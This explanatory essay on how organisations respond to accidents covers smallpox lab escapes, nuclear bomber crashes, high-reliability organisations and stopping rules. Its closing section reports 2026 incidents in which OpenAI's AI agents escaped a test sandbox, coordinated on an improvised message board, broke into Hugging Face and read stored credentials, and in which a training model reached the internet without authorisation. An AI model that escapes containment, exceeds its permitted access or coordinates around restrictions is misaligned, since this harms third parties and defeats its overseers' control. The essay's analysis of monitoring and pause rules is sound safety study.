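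Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The policy continues the 2025 suspension until they have done so and the review system is in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* likewise keeps flagged research on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. The ban covers only federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted in a 17 November summary that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The government "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight and warned that refusing might affect their chances of getting federal money later. A private company that never intends to apply for federal money has little financial reason to comply.

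## What changes after an accident, and for how long

British laboratories came under outside review in the 1970s, much as American ones are now. In 1973 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in London and killed two people. Committees wrote new safety codes, and the government set up a group of experts to inspect laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham that the group had approved.

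### Smallpox in Birmingham

The Birmingham laboratory may already have caused an outbreak in 1966, when 73 people in the West Midlands caught a mild form of smallpox and none died. The first was probably a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, who worked on the floor above the laboratory. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980), the official inquiry into the later escape, found that researchers had been growing the same mild form of the virus between 7 and 10 February 1966. The photographer fell ill on 18 February, which fits smallpox's incubation period of 7 to 17 days.

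Nobody held a formal inquiry in 1966. Smallpox was still common abroad, and people assumed that a traveller had brought it in. The head of the department asked two outside experts to check the laboratory's safety. Both were satisfied, although staff handled the virus on open benches, as other laboratories did at the time. Twelve years later, Shooter's team thought the laboratory was the likely source but could no longer prove it.

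Nobody had traced the 1966 outbreak to the laboratory, so it did not count against the laboratory's record. An inspector from the expert group spent half a day there in February 1976, and nobody mentioned the outbreak. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room, all of which the new code called for. The group approved the laboratory anyway, partly because Henry Bedson, who headed it, was a respected and careful virologist. Experts also believed that people had worked safely with smallpox for many years, often in worse conditions.

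The approval required Bedson to reapply if the staff, facilities or work changed significantly. All three changed, but he did not reapply. He had told the inspector that he would supervise the smallpox work personally, but he was soon busy running the whole department. A research student who was not on the approved list took over many of the experiments, and staff began doing some work with live virus outside the safety cabinet.

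By then the World Health Organization (WHO) had almost eradicated smallpox and wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus. In 1977 it declined to make Birmingham one of its permanent centres, but it gave Bedson until the end of 1978 to finish his research. He was trying to distinguish smallpox from similar animal viruses that might one day infect people. In April 1978 WHO told Bedson that the expected benefit "far exceeds the minimal risk". Its inspectors visited in May and reported "considerable reservations", because neither the rooms nor the working practices met WHO's recommendations. Bedson replied that the risks "must be minimal" and cited the long history of laboratory work with smallpox. WHO kept to the timetable and did not tell the university or the British health department what its inspectors had found.

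Giving Bedson's team a few months to finish limited how long the danger would last, but the deadline also gave them a reason to hurry. They received 22 more strains of the virus in late May, and the pace of work then rose, perhaps tenfold. If the risk rose in proportion, seven months at the new pace would have been as dangerous as almost six years at the old one.

Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same studio as the 1966 patient, fell ill on 11 August 1978. She died a month later, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Bedson examined the samples that confirmed Parker's illness, on 24 August. That day he received a letter in which a WHO inspector advised him to upgrade the laboratory or stop the work "at the earliest possible date". He took his own life two weeks later.

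### The disputed route

Shooter's team had no doubt that the virus came from the laboratory, but they were not certain how it reached Parker. They thought it had most probably travelled up a service duct to a room where she telephoned suppliers. She placed unusually many orders on 25 July, when staff were working with the strain that infected her, and in tests, tracer particles released in the laboratory reached the telephone room. But a colleague who visited both the laboratory and her studio could also have carried the virus on hands or clothes.

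The Health and Safety Executive prosecuted the university, and magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the dismissal to mean that it was not at fault at all and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. Several smallpox experts had testified that infection through the air was unlikely. The argument has continued. Mortimer (2018), in a review of Mark Pallen's book *The Last Days of Smallpox*, credits Pallen with a new explanation of the escape, and adds that in hindsight the university should already have abandoned the work.

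How the virus got out matters a great deal for choosing a repair, because sealing the duct would have done nothing about a contaminated sleeve. It matters much less for the decision to let the work continue, because WHO's inspectors had already seen poor practices in May, before the virus escaped.

### Armed bombers in the air

During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept some B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear bombs on board, so that a surprise attack on their bases could not destroy them all. On 24 January 1961, one of these bombers broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. It was carrying two bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A government engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

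The flights continued, and in 1964 the Air Force strengthened the B-52's wings, which had proved prone to fatigue. On 17 January 1966, another armed B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling near Palomares in Spain, and seven of the eleven men on the two aircraft died. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off on impact with the ground and scattered plutonium over the area. A third bomb landed largely intact, and the Navy recovered the fourth from the seabed.

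After the 1966 Palomares accident, the United States stopped flying nuclear weapons over Spain. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed cutting the alert flights because missiles and early-warning radar were taking over their role. Military commanders objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. On 21 January 1968, a cabin fire caused one of these bombers to crash on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crew member died, and plutonium contaminated the ice. The Air Force then ended the flights.

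The Thule crash came no closer to a nuclear explosion than the Goldsboro crash had, and it killed fewer people than the Palomares accident. By 1968, though, the flights were less useful to the military and had become a diplomatic problem, because Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially barred nuclear weapons from its territory. So the crash probably decided a debate that supporters of the flights were already losing.

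### What changed after each accident

The responses at Los Alamos, on the space shuttle and on the 737 MAX followed a similar course.

| Programme | After an earlier accident | After a later accident |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-assembled experiments at Los Alamos | 1945: required a second person and audible warnings | 1946: moved everyone a quarter of a mile away |
| Smallpox research in Birmingham | 1966: asked two outside experts to check safety | 1978: ended the research |
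| Airborne nuclear alert | 1961: strengthened the wings (in 1964). 1966: flew fewer bombers, and none over Spain | 1968: ended the flights |
| Space shuttle | 1986: redesigned the booster joint and reorganised safety staff | 2003: removed the foam ramp, began inspecting the heat shield in orbit and set a plan to retire the fleet |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2018: sent pilots instructions and began work on new software | 2019: grounded the fleet, then required new software and simulator training |

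In most of these cases, people kept doing much the same work with the same hazard after the earlier response, under better rules or with one part repaired. The later response usually reduced their exposure or ended the work.

This table leaves out every programme that had one accident, tightened its rules and never had another, so it does not show that early responses usually fail. Perrow's objection to studying only failures applies here. The right-hand column has the opposite bias. It makes the last response look effective, because a programme that has ended cannot have another accident.

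NASA's response to *Challenger* also did some good. The shuttle flew 87 missions safely before the *Columbia* disaster, and when NASA later reconstructed the risk, it found that the risk had fallen substantially after *Challenger*.

### Do organisations learn more from failure?

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) ran a fairer test by following the whole rocket launch industry, including organisations that never had a second accident. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they studied more than 4,600 orbital launches, 426 of which failed, by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's chance of another failure changed as it accumulated successes and failures.

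Launch organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterwards. A year later, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% from a success. These figures measure the effect of past launches on later results, since nobody tested what the engineers remembered. If the losses continued at the same rates, half the benefit of a failure would be gone in about six years, and half the benefit of a success in under eight months. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that the two researchers found little significant learning from success.

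These results are less secure than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that the usual method can produce apparent learning from random numbers, and it lists the rocket study among those that use this method. If a company's launches fail purely by chance, its history can still be divided into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the count of past failures stays the same while the count of past successes rises, so the failure always comes when the success count is highest. In a model that includes both counts, past successes therefore appear to make the next failure more likely. Past failures then appear to make it less likely, to offset that effect, and this looks like learning from failure.

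Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of data in which no learning took place. The method should have found a significant effect in about 5% of them, but it found one in closer to half. They then tried it on 41,704 American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The hospitals appeared to learn from their failures, but the apparent learning was twice as strong when a computer assigned the deaths at random.

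A simpler test that avoids the problem is to check whether the next patient at the same hospital is safer after a death. In a larger set of nearly 112,000 transplants, the next patient was, if anything, more likely to die. There was also little sign of learning when the test covered the previous ten operations. But ten operations take about three months at the average pace, so the test could miss learning at a hospital that needs a year to change its procedures.

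Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the rocket data, and they say their results do not necessarily refute earlier studies, which varied in their details. The Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* announcement, however, says the flaw has shaped the conclusions of an entire literature. Until someone reanalyses the launches with a sounder method, the figures of 89% and 34% are weak evidence of how long lessons last.

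### Caution that wears off

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) gives better evidence that caution fades. It develops a theory from the *Challenger* and *Columbia* disasters and tests it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), the study followed 146 pharmaceutical companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. An error could be a drug's withdrawal for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve it, or a new boxed warning on its label.

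After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. This caution declined over time. The researchers concluded that organisations swing between safety and other goals because they find it very hard to focus on both at once.

The flaw that Bennett and Snyder found matters less here, because patents and trials are not part of a count of past errors. But patents and trials show where a company puts its effort, which is only loosely related to how safe its drugs are. A regulator may have prompted some of the extra trials. And a company that has found and fixed a problem has good reason to return to developing medicines, so a decline in testing need not mean that it has forgotten the problem. The decline is dangerous when people relax only because nothing has gone wrong lately.

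### Why some corrections last

Haunschild and colleagues attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, complacency, reorganisation, investors and new leaders. Birmingham is an example of how turnover can contribute. In July 1973, after the London escape, a university committee decided to offer smallpox vaccination to every department in the medical school, and staff there were told by circular. Parker joined in 1975. Members of her department could not recall being offered vaccination, and the university's new list of requirements in 1977 omitted it for departments like hers. She was last vaccinated in 1966, and smallpox vaccine gives nearly complete protection for only about two years. If 15% of an organisation's staff leave every year, only 44% of those who received a circular will still be there five years later.

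Other corrections last but are too narrow to prevent different kinds of accident. Stronger wings could not prevent a collision or a cabin fire. No shuttle was lost to a booster joint failure after NASA redesigned the joint, but the new design could not protect *Columbia* from the foam that struck its wing. The *Columbia* investigators also found that schedule pressure and a weak safety programme, both present before the 1986 *Challenger* accident, had returned to NASA. Unlike a redesigned joint, a strong safety office has to justify its budget every year, which gets harder as the accident recedes.

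Shooter concluded that human skill should not be a substitute for physical barriers to a pathogen's escape. That seems right, but barriers also need maintenance. Workmen had sealed the panels over the service ducts before smallpox work began at Birmingham in the 1960s, but by 1978 the panels had gaps around them. Nobody had tested the filters in the outer room's safety cabinet since the university bought it in 1966.

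The most durable corrections removed the exposure to the hazard. Bombs kept in storage cannot fall out of an aircraft, even after the staff change. But removing the exposure can mean giving up the benefits of the activity, so organisations accept it most readily when they would lose little by it. Missiles had largely replaced the bombers, smallpox no longer circulated, and remote control let the Los Alamos physicists continue their experiments from a safe distance. The shuttle and the 737 MAX, which were still very valuable to the organisations that ran them, both returned to flight.

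Britain had three laboratories holding smallpox virus in July 1978 and one by the end of that year. Today only two specialist facilities in the world keep it, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. The virus may not stay confined to them. In 2017 scientists built infectious horsepox, a related virus, from its genetic sequence, and someone might be able to make smallpox the same way.

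## Organisations that run hazards with few accidents

Los Alamos moved its staff away from the hazard. Some organisations cannot do this, yet they have very few accidents. They are the best evidence against the idea that drift ends in disaster, because their staff also improvise, work to tight schedules and rely on unwritten practice. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations, a term from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s.

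### Landing jets on a ship

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed two aircraft carriers through training and across the Pacific. The working conditions seemed likely to cause frequent accidents. Crews landed jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs, and many of the sailors were about 20 years old. Almost the entire crew changed every 40 months. No manual explained how to run the whole ship, so people learned much of the work from each other.

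On an aircraft carrier, four engines controlled the cables that caught landing aircraft, and crews had to adjust each engine to suit the aircraft's speed and weight. Up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening as they did so, and experienced listeners reacted almost at once to anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had landed on the *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and there was no record of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. By the rule of three, the risk of such a loss was below about 1 in 330,000 per setting. Experienced crew thought there had been perhaps six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years.

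Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations if they saw a danger, without asking anyone first. The psychologist Karl Weick, who also studied these organisations, later described such habits as "preoccupation with failure" and "deference to expertise".

Staff turnover helped erase the safety lessons at the Birmingham smallpox laboratory, but Rochlin and colleagues thought it made aircraft carriers safer. Newcomers questioned old procedures, long-serving petty officers defended them, and nearly everyone was teaching or learning a job. This training takes a lot of time at sea. When the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from one carrier's preparation, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

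The carrier researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, whereas most accident research has the opposite weakness of starting from failures. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original research covered only parts of organisations, which may not have represented the whole. *Enterprise* itself had recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of a demanding exercise. Roberts thought the flight deck's rule about halting work would also help on the more formal navigation bridge.

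### Accidents that no one can design out

Charles Perrow doubted that good habits could prevent every accident. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, which made the accident worse.

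As Roberto explains, Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that people do not expect and often cannot see. On a simple assembly line, a broken machine stops the next one and everybody can see why, but in a nuclear plant one fault can affect several systems at once. In a tightly coupled system, steps must happen quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is wrong. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

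Perrow's theory is hard to test, because its supporters can say of any complex system with a clean record that its accident has not happened yet. People also disagree about which systems it covers. Many scholars have put commercial aviation in Perrow's dangerous category, but Marais, Dulac and Leveson argue that designers deliberately made American air traffic control loosely coupled, so that trouble with one flight rarely endangers another. Rochlin and colleagues likewise noted that controllers kept aircraft five miles apart to leave room for error. If so, air traffic control's good record shows that designers can sometimes avoid the conditions Perrow warned about, and does not refute his theory. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) concludes that research on high-reliability organisations is of limited use for complex, high-risk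 systems.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The limits of safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and there had never been one. But by the rule of three, 48 years without an accidental nuclear explosion was still consistent with a risk of up to about 6% a year. So Sagan searched formerly classified archives for close calls, and examined what had caused them and what people had learned.

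One case was the B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968. Besides carrying bombs, it was watching the base's early-warning radar so that commanders wouldn't mistake a broken communications link for an attack. If it had crashed into the radar and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the aircraft and the radar at once, as they would in a Soviet attack, and could easily have mistaken the accident for one.

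In a summary of this research, also called *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why nuclear organisations cannot be as safe as they hope. Extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several devices to fail together. Failures spread quickly because the systems are tightly coupled. People protect their own interests, which limits what they learn from accidents and near misses.

Shared causes of failure can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a safety device fails once in 100 uses. Two independent devices would both fail once in 10,000 uses. But if one failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as the loss of a shared power supply, the pair will fail about once in 1,700 uses. A third device on the same power supply would improve that only to about once in 2,000.

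Sagan's findings support Perrow, but they do not prove that a serious accident was unavoidable. Every close call ended without a nuclear explosion. In some cases the safeguards worked, while in others the outcome depended on luck. The archives show that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe, even with enormous resources.

### The collision over the Potomac

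On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Air traffic control was one of the three systems the Berkeley group had studied. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, presented its analysis to Congress in its chair's testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

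A helicopter route along the river passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying the route correctly might pass only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the aeroplanes.

That night the helicopter crew twice said they could see the jet. The controller told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. A conflict alarm sounded in the tower, as it had during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic but gave no command to climb or descend, because its designers had suppressed such commands below 900 feet.

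The danger had been visible for years, although the collision looks like a normal accident, with several small failures combining in a few seconds. Between January 2018 and February 2025, flight data showed 4,067 times when an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 when they came within 500 feet. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*, a near-collision in 2013 led a working group to recommend moving helicopters away from the airport. The FAA never did so. After the 2025 accident, it took about six weeks to delete that part of the route from its charts.

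The system as a whole may still have been loosely coupled, but there was no slack left at this spot. The researcher Scott Snook had argued that coupling can change with the situation, after studying a 1994 incident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. Homendy's testimony also describes how reliance on pilots led controllers and crews to drift. An Army instructor admitted sometimes answering a traffic warning about a distant aircraft before seeing it. Controllers assumed that a pilot who claimed to see an aircraft really did, so they were less ready to step in. An organisation can therefore have an excellent overall record and still be drifting towards an accident in one place.

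### Reporting without blame

Confidential reporting is meant to overcome structural secrecy and the fear of blame. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Washington's Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning to TWA's.

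The FAA responded by paying NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect reports from anyone in aviation. NASA removes names from the reports before sharing them, and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports since 1976 and more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. It also says the reports helped shape a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical moments, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

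People who report their own rule violations can often avoid a penalty, but NASA notes that this protection covers only inadvertent violations. A pilot who has learned a shortcut from colleagues may doubt that the protection applies, so the system may receive fewer reports of habits that have come to seem normal. Reports are also useful only if someone acts on them. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that the FAA already had data on repeated close encounters and recommendations from its own local staff.

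### Authority to stop

A sailor who can halt landings does not have to convince a manager with a schedule to keep. This authority interrupts production pressure and puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it works only if people can be wrong without punishment. Suppose a halt costs £10,000 and a crash costs £50 million. A halt is worthwhile whenever it removes a risk of a crash greater than 1 in 5,000, so even when sailors use this authority well, most of their halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. Superiors on the carriers might review or criticise a mistaken halt, but they did not penalise the sailor, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

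The authority to stop an operation is easier to grant when stopping causes little delay. Aircraft can usually circle for a few minutes, whereas the temperature limit Thiokol's engineers wanted NASA to accept might have grounded the shuttle for months. Carrier crews found it harder to object to an entire deployment. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation that was reluctant to admit it was not ready until the danger was already high.

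People may also have the authority and not use it. In February 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and killed nine people. According to APSF (2003), an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, the sonar operator and another technician did not question their captain's actions, although their jobs required it. APSF says the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. If reliability can change that quickly, calling an organisation highly reliable does little to help predict how it will behave tomorrow.

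### Rules for stopping, set in advance

A stopping rule can interrupt both normalisation of deviance and escalation of commitment because people set it before they have a reason to move the limit. The evidence for such rules comes mainly from individual cases, and the Washington collision shows what can happen without one. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although two people could have divided the work. He felt "a little overwhelmed" with about ten aircraft, and said he would have asked to split the work if two more helicopters had arrived. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft. Enough staff were available, but the tower's procedures did not specify when a controller should ask for relief. With a limit of, say, ten aircraft, he would not have had to judge his own workload when he was busiest.

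Collision-avoidance systems on airliners come with a good rule. Pilots are trained to promptly obey a command from the system to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them something else. Homendy testified that the jet's crew would probably have followed such a command, and that this might have prevented the accident. But the system did not issue these commands so close to the ground, because too many of them would have been unnecessary. That concern was reasonable, since people stop responding to alarms that are usually false, and an earlier study estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts in air traffic control were a nuisance.

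Repeated waivers can also weaken a rule, as they did with NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters. Visual separation near Washington had a similar weakness, since a pilot could obtain it by claiming to see the other aircraft. A stopping rule is stronger if its trigger is easy to measure and the people who want to continue cannot waive the rule.

### Small penalties, applied often

Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, argue that workers' behaviour on routine jobs depends more on pressure and rewards from supervisors than on fear of injury, because people give too little weight to harm that is rare, delayed or likely to fall on others. Frequent small penalties are meant to correct this by giving unsafe work an immediate consequence.

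In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (2010), Erev, Ingram and colleagues had 80 students play a game in groups of four for 200 rounds. One button earned 1 point. The other, which counted as breaking a rule, earned 3 points, or nothing if the computer punished the choice. In some groups, the computer punished one rule-breaker per round. In others, it punished every violation until it reached a limit of 200 punishments. Students broke the rule 67% of the time in the first kind of group and 8% in the second. The stricter policy also led to fewer punishments, an average of 56 compared with more than 190.

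Students in the first kind of group may have been choosing sensibly, because if all four broke the rule, each earned 2.25 points on average, more than twice the reward for obeying. Early, consistent enforcement worked partly because it kept rule-breaking from becoming common enough to be safe.

*On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement* (Roth, Plonsky and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the problem of rare accidents. Players read the odds and then made 60 choices. A reckless choice earned 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points otherwise, so on average it lost slightly more than it gained. Players acted responsibly only 9% of the time, and protecting responsible players from other people's recklessness made no difference. When every reckless choice also carried a 1.2-point penalty, players acted responsibly 85% of the time, or 60% when enforcement occasionally failed.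 The penalty equalled the average loss from the rare accident (2% of 60 points), yet the risk of that accident alone had deterred hardly anyone. The penalty also made recklessness a worse choice overall, so the improvement was not purely psychological.

In other experiments that held the average fine constant, frequent inspections with small fines still reduced violations more than rare inspections with large ones. But in simulations by Erev and colleagues, the benefit of consistent enforcement largely disappeared when the chance of detection fell below about 30%, even with larger fines to compensate.

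Preparing for severe penalties can get in the way of giving mild ones. At one university, exam supervisors began each exam by mapping where students sat, which would help to prove cheating later. Erev and colleagues asked some supervisors to wait 50 minutes before drawing the map, so that they were free to give early warnings. In all seven courses tested, students in these supervisors' rooms reported less cheating than students in the other rooms, although the study measured only their impressions.

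A penalty can also push people towards a different danger. Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, gave people one safe option and two risky ones, and charged them for choosing the more attractive risky one. A moderate charge made their choices safer, but a charge that was too high made them less safe. A laboratory that penalises one shortcut heavily should therefore check what its staff do instead.

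### What novel research cannot borrow

These safeguards work best against acts that people already know are dangerous, such as working without goggles, which supervisors can penalise. Nobody can write a rule against a mistake that no one has recognised. Much of the Navy's written guidance was what Rochlin and colleagues called a "book of historical errors". They expected the Soviet Navy, which was then fitting out its first large carrier, to lose lives while it learned.

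Commercial aviation has gained the same kind of knowledge from millions of flights. Most errors are survivable, and the rest of the industry can learn even from a crash that kills everyone on board. The aircraft carrier *Enterprise* alone made more than 1,800 landings for every flight the space shuttle made in thirty years. A laboratory working with a new pathogen may do only a few comparable experiments, and its first serious failure could spread the pathogen far beyond the building.

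Pilots and deck crews also find out quickly whether a landing has gone wrong. A laboratory worker infected with smallpox could feel well for one or two weeks and might never learn which step had caused it. After an air accident, independent investigators publish their findings, so every airline can use them. By contrast, Soviet officials kept the causes of the Leningrad reactor accident from the people running similar reactors, and Sagan had to wait for archives to open.

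Research programmes don't need a long safety record before they can share reports of near misses and give junior staff authority to stop work. They can also rehearse, as aircraft carrier crews do. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists simulation and imagining possible failures among the practices researchers recommend. Laboratories can practise with harmless microbes, and engineers can test parts until they break. But a rehearsal covers only the conditions people think to include. Boeing's fuselage tests, for example, left out salt water.

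## Warnings and pauses at AI companies in 2026

Frontier AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well they could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, to contain them.

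Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot", although its staff had already received several warnings.

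### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with a detailed timeline. These were the main decisions.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No known halt |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
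| 5 July | An internal service had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, repaired it and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alarm | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |
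| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI took another week to find out. It learned of the break-in when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and Hugging Face said it had already done so because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026).

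The team that saw the message board in late May and the responders on 27 June both knew that agents were communicating without permission. But by OpenAI's account, the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff repaired the faults they had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the board. Restarting probably looked reasonable to those leaders, given what they knew. Anyone who had connected the three events would have seen that agents were repeatedly cooperating to get around restrictions, a problem that repairing one service could not fix.

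The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. Hacking tests are designed to produce suspicious activity, so an alarm during one is weak evidence of trouble. Responders who stopped a test at every alarm would finish almost none. But these responders had also found agents coordinating with each other, which was not part of the test. The responders' reasons are unknown. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

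It is unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff "advised", and the technical report does not identify who made the final decision. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old ones were vague. OpenAI was still building a tool that could halt tests across the company, and on 19 July responders took about five and a half hours after the alarm to begin shutting down the test. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including login credentials for its own security monitoring tool. OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the main model's family on 29 July, nine days after it had recognised the intrusion.

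OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". It had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test, and the responders on 27 June let the test continue even though they had an alert.

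### The first pause

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (the training stage where a model learns from rewards) on the latest models it planned to release. It disclosed both steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

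OpenAI has explained its pause in different ways. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and said that an unreleased model called Astra had crossed a danger threshold for hacking, at which its own policy required a pause. In a later statement, it presented the pause as a commitment it had acted on after the Hugging Face break-in. A pause caused by the threshold would mean that a stopping rule set in advance had worked, while one caused by the break-in would be the usual tightening after an accident. The dates fit the break-in better, because the pause began in late July and OpenAI made its decision about Astra on 7 August, though it may have had early evidence before then.

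Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a good sign and argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) cautions that how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure.

### Pause unless the alert is false

In August, OpenAI also published a rule that changed what happens when responders are unsure whether an alert is real. Monitoring software pages safety, security and research staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

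The test continued on 27 June because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, anyone who wants to continue must justify doing so. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite requirement on the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they had to prove that the shuttle was not ready.

In an invented example, 5 of every 100 such alerts are real. Within half an hour, responders can rule out 76 of the 95 false alarms and confirm 2 of the 5 real incidents, which leaves 22 doubtful alerts, 3 of them real. If work continues until somebody proves there is a danger, those three incidents continue. Under the new rule, responders stop all three but also pause work unnecessarily 19 times. This is worthwhile if letting an incident continue is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary pause.

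The rule covers only the most severe alerts, so its reach depends heavily on how the software grades them. A sighting like the one in late May, when people happened to notice something odd, might never trigger it. The process can also be slow compared with how fast agents act. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, and responders then have another 30 minutes. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials with each other 26 minutes after they first got private data out of its servers. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to stop the work automatically.

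Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company will have to justify this cost every year, as it would the cost of a strong safety office.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained unauthorised access to the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was trivial. The model's task was to identify the author of a blog post, and most of the replies did not help.

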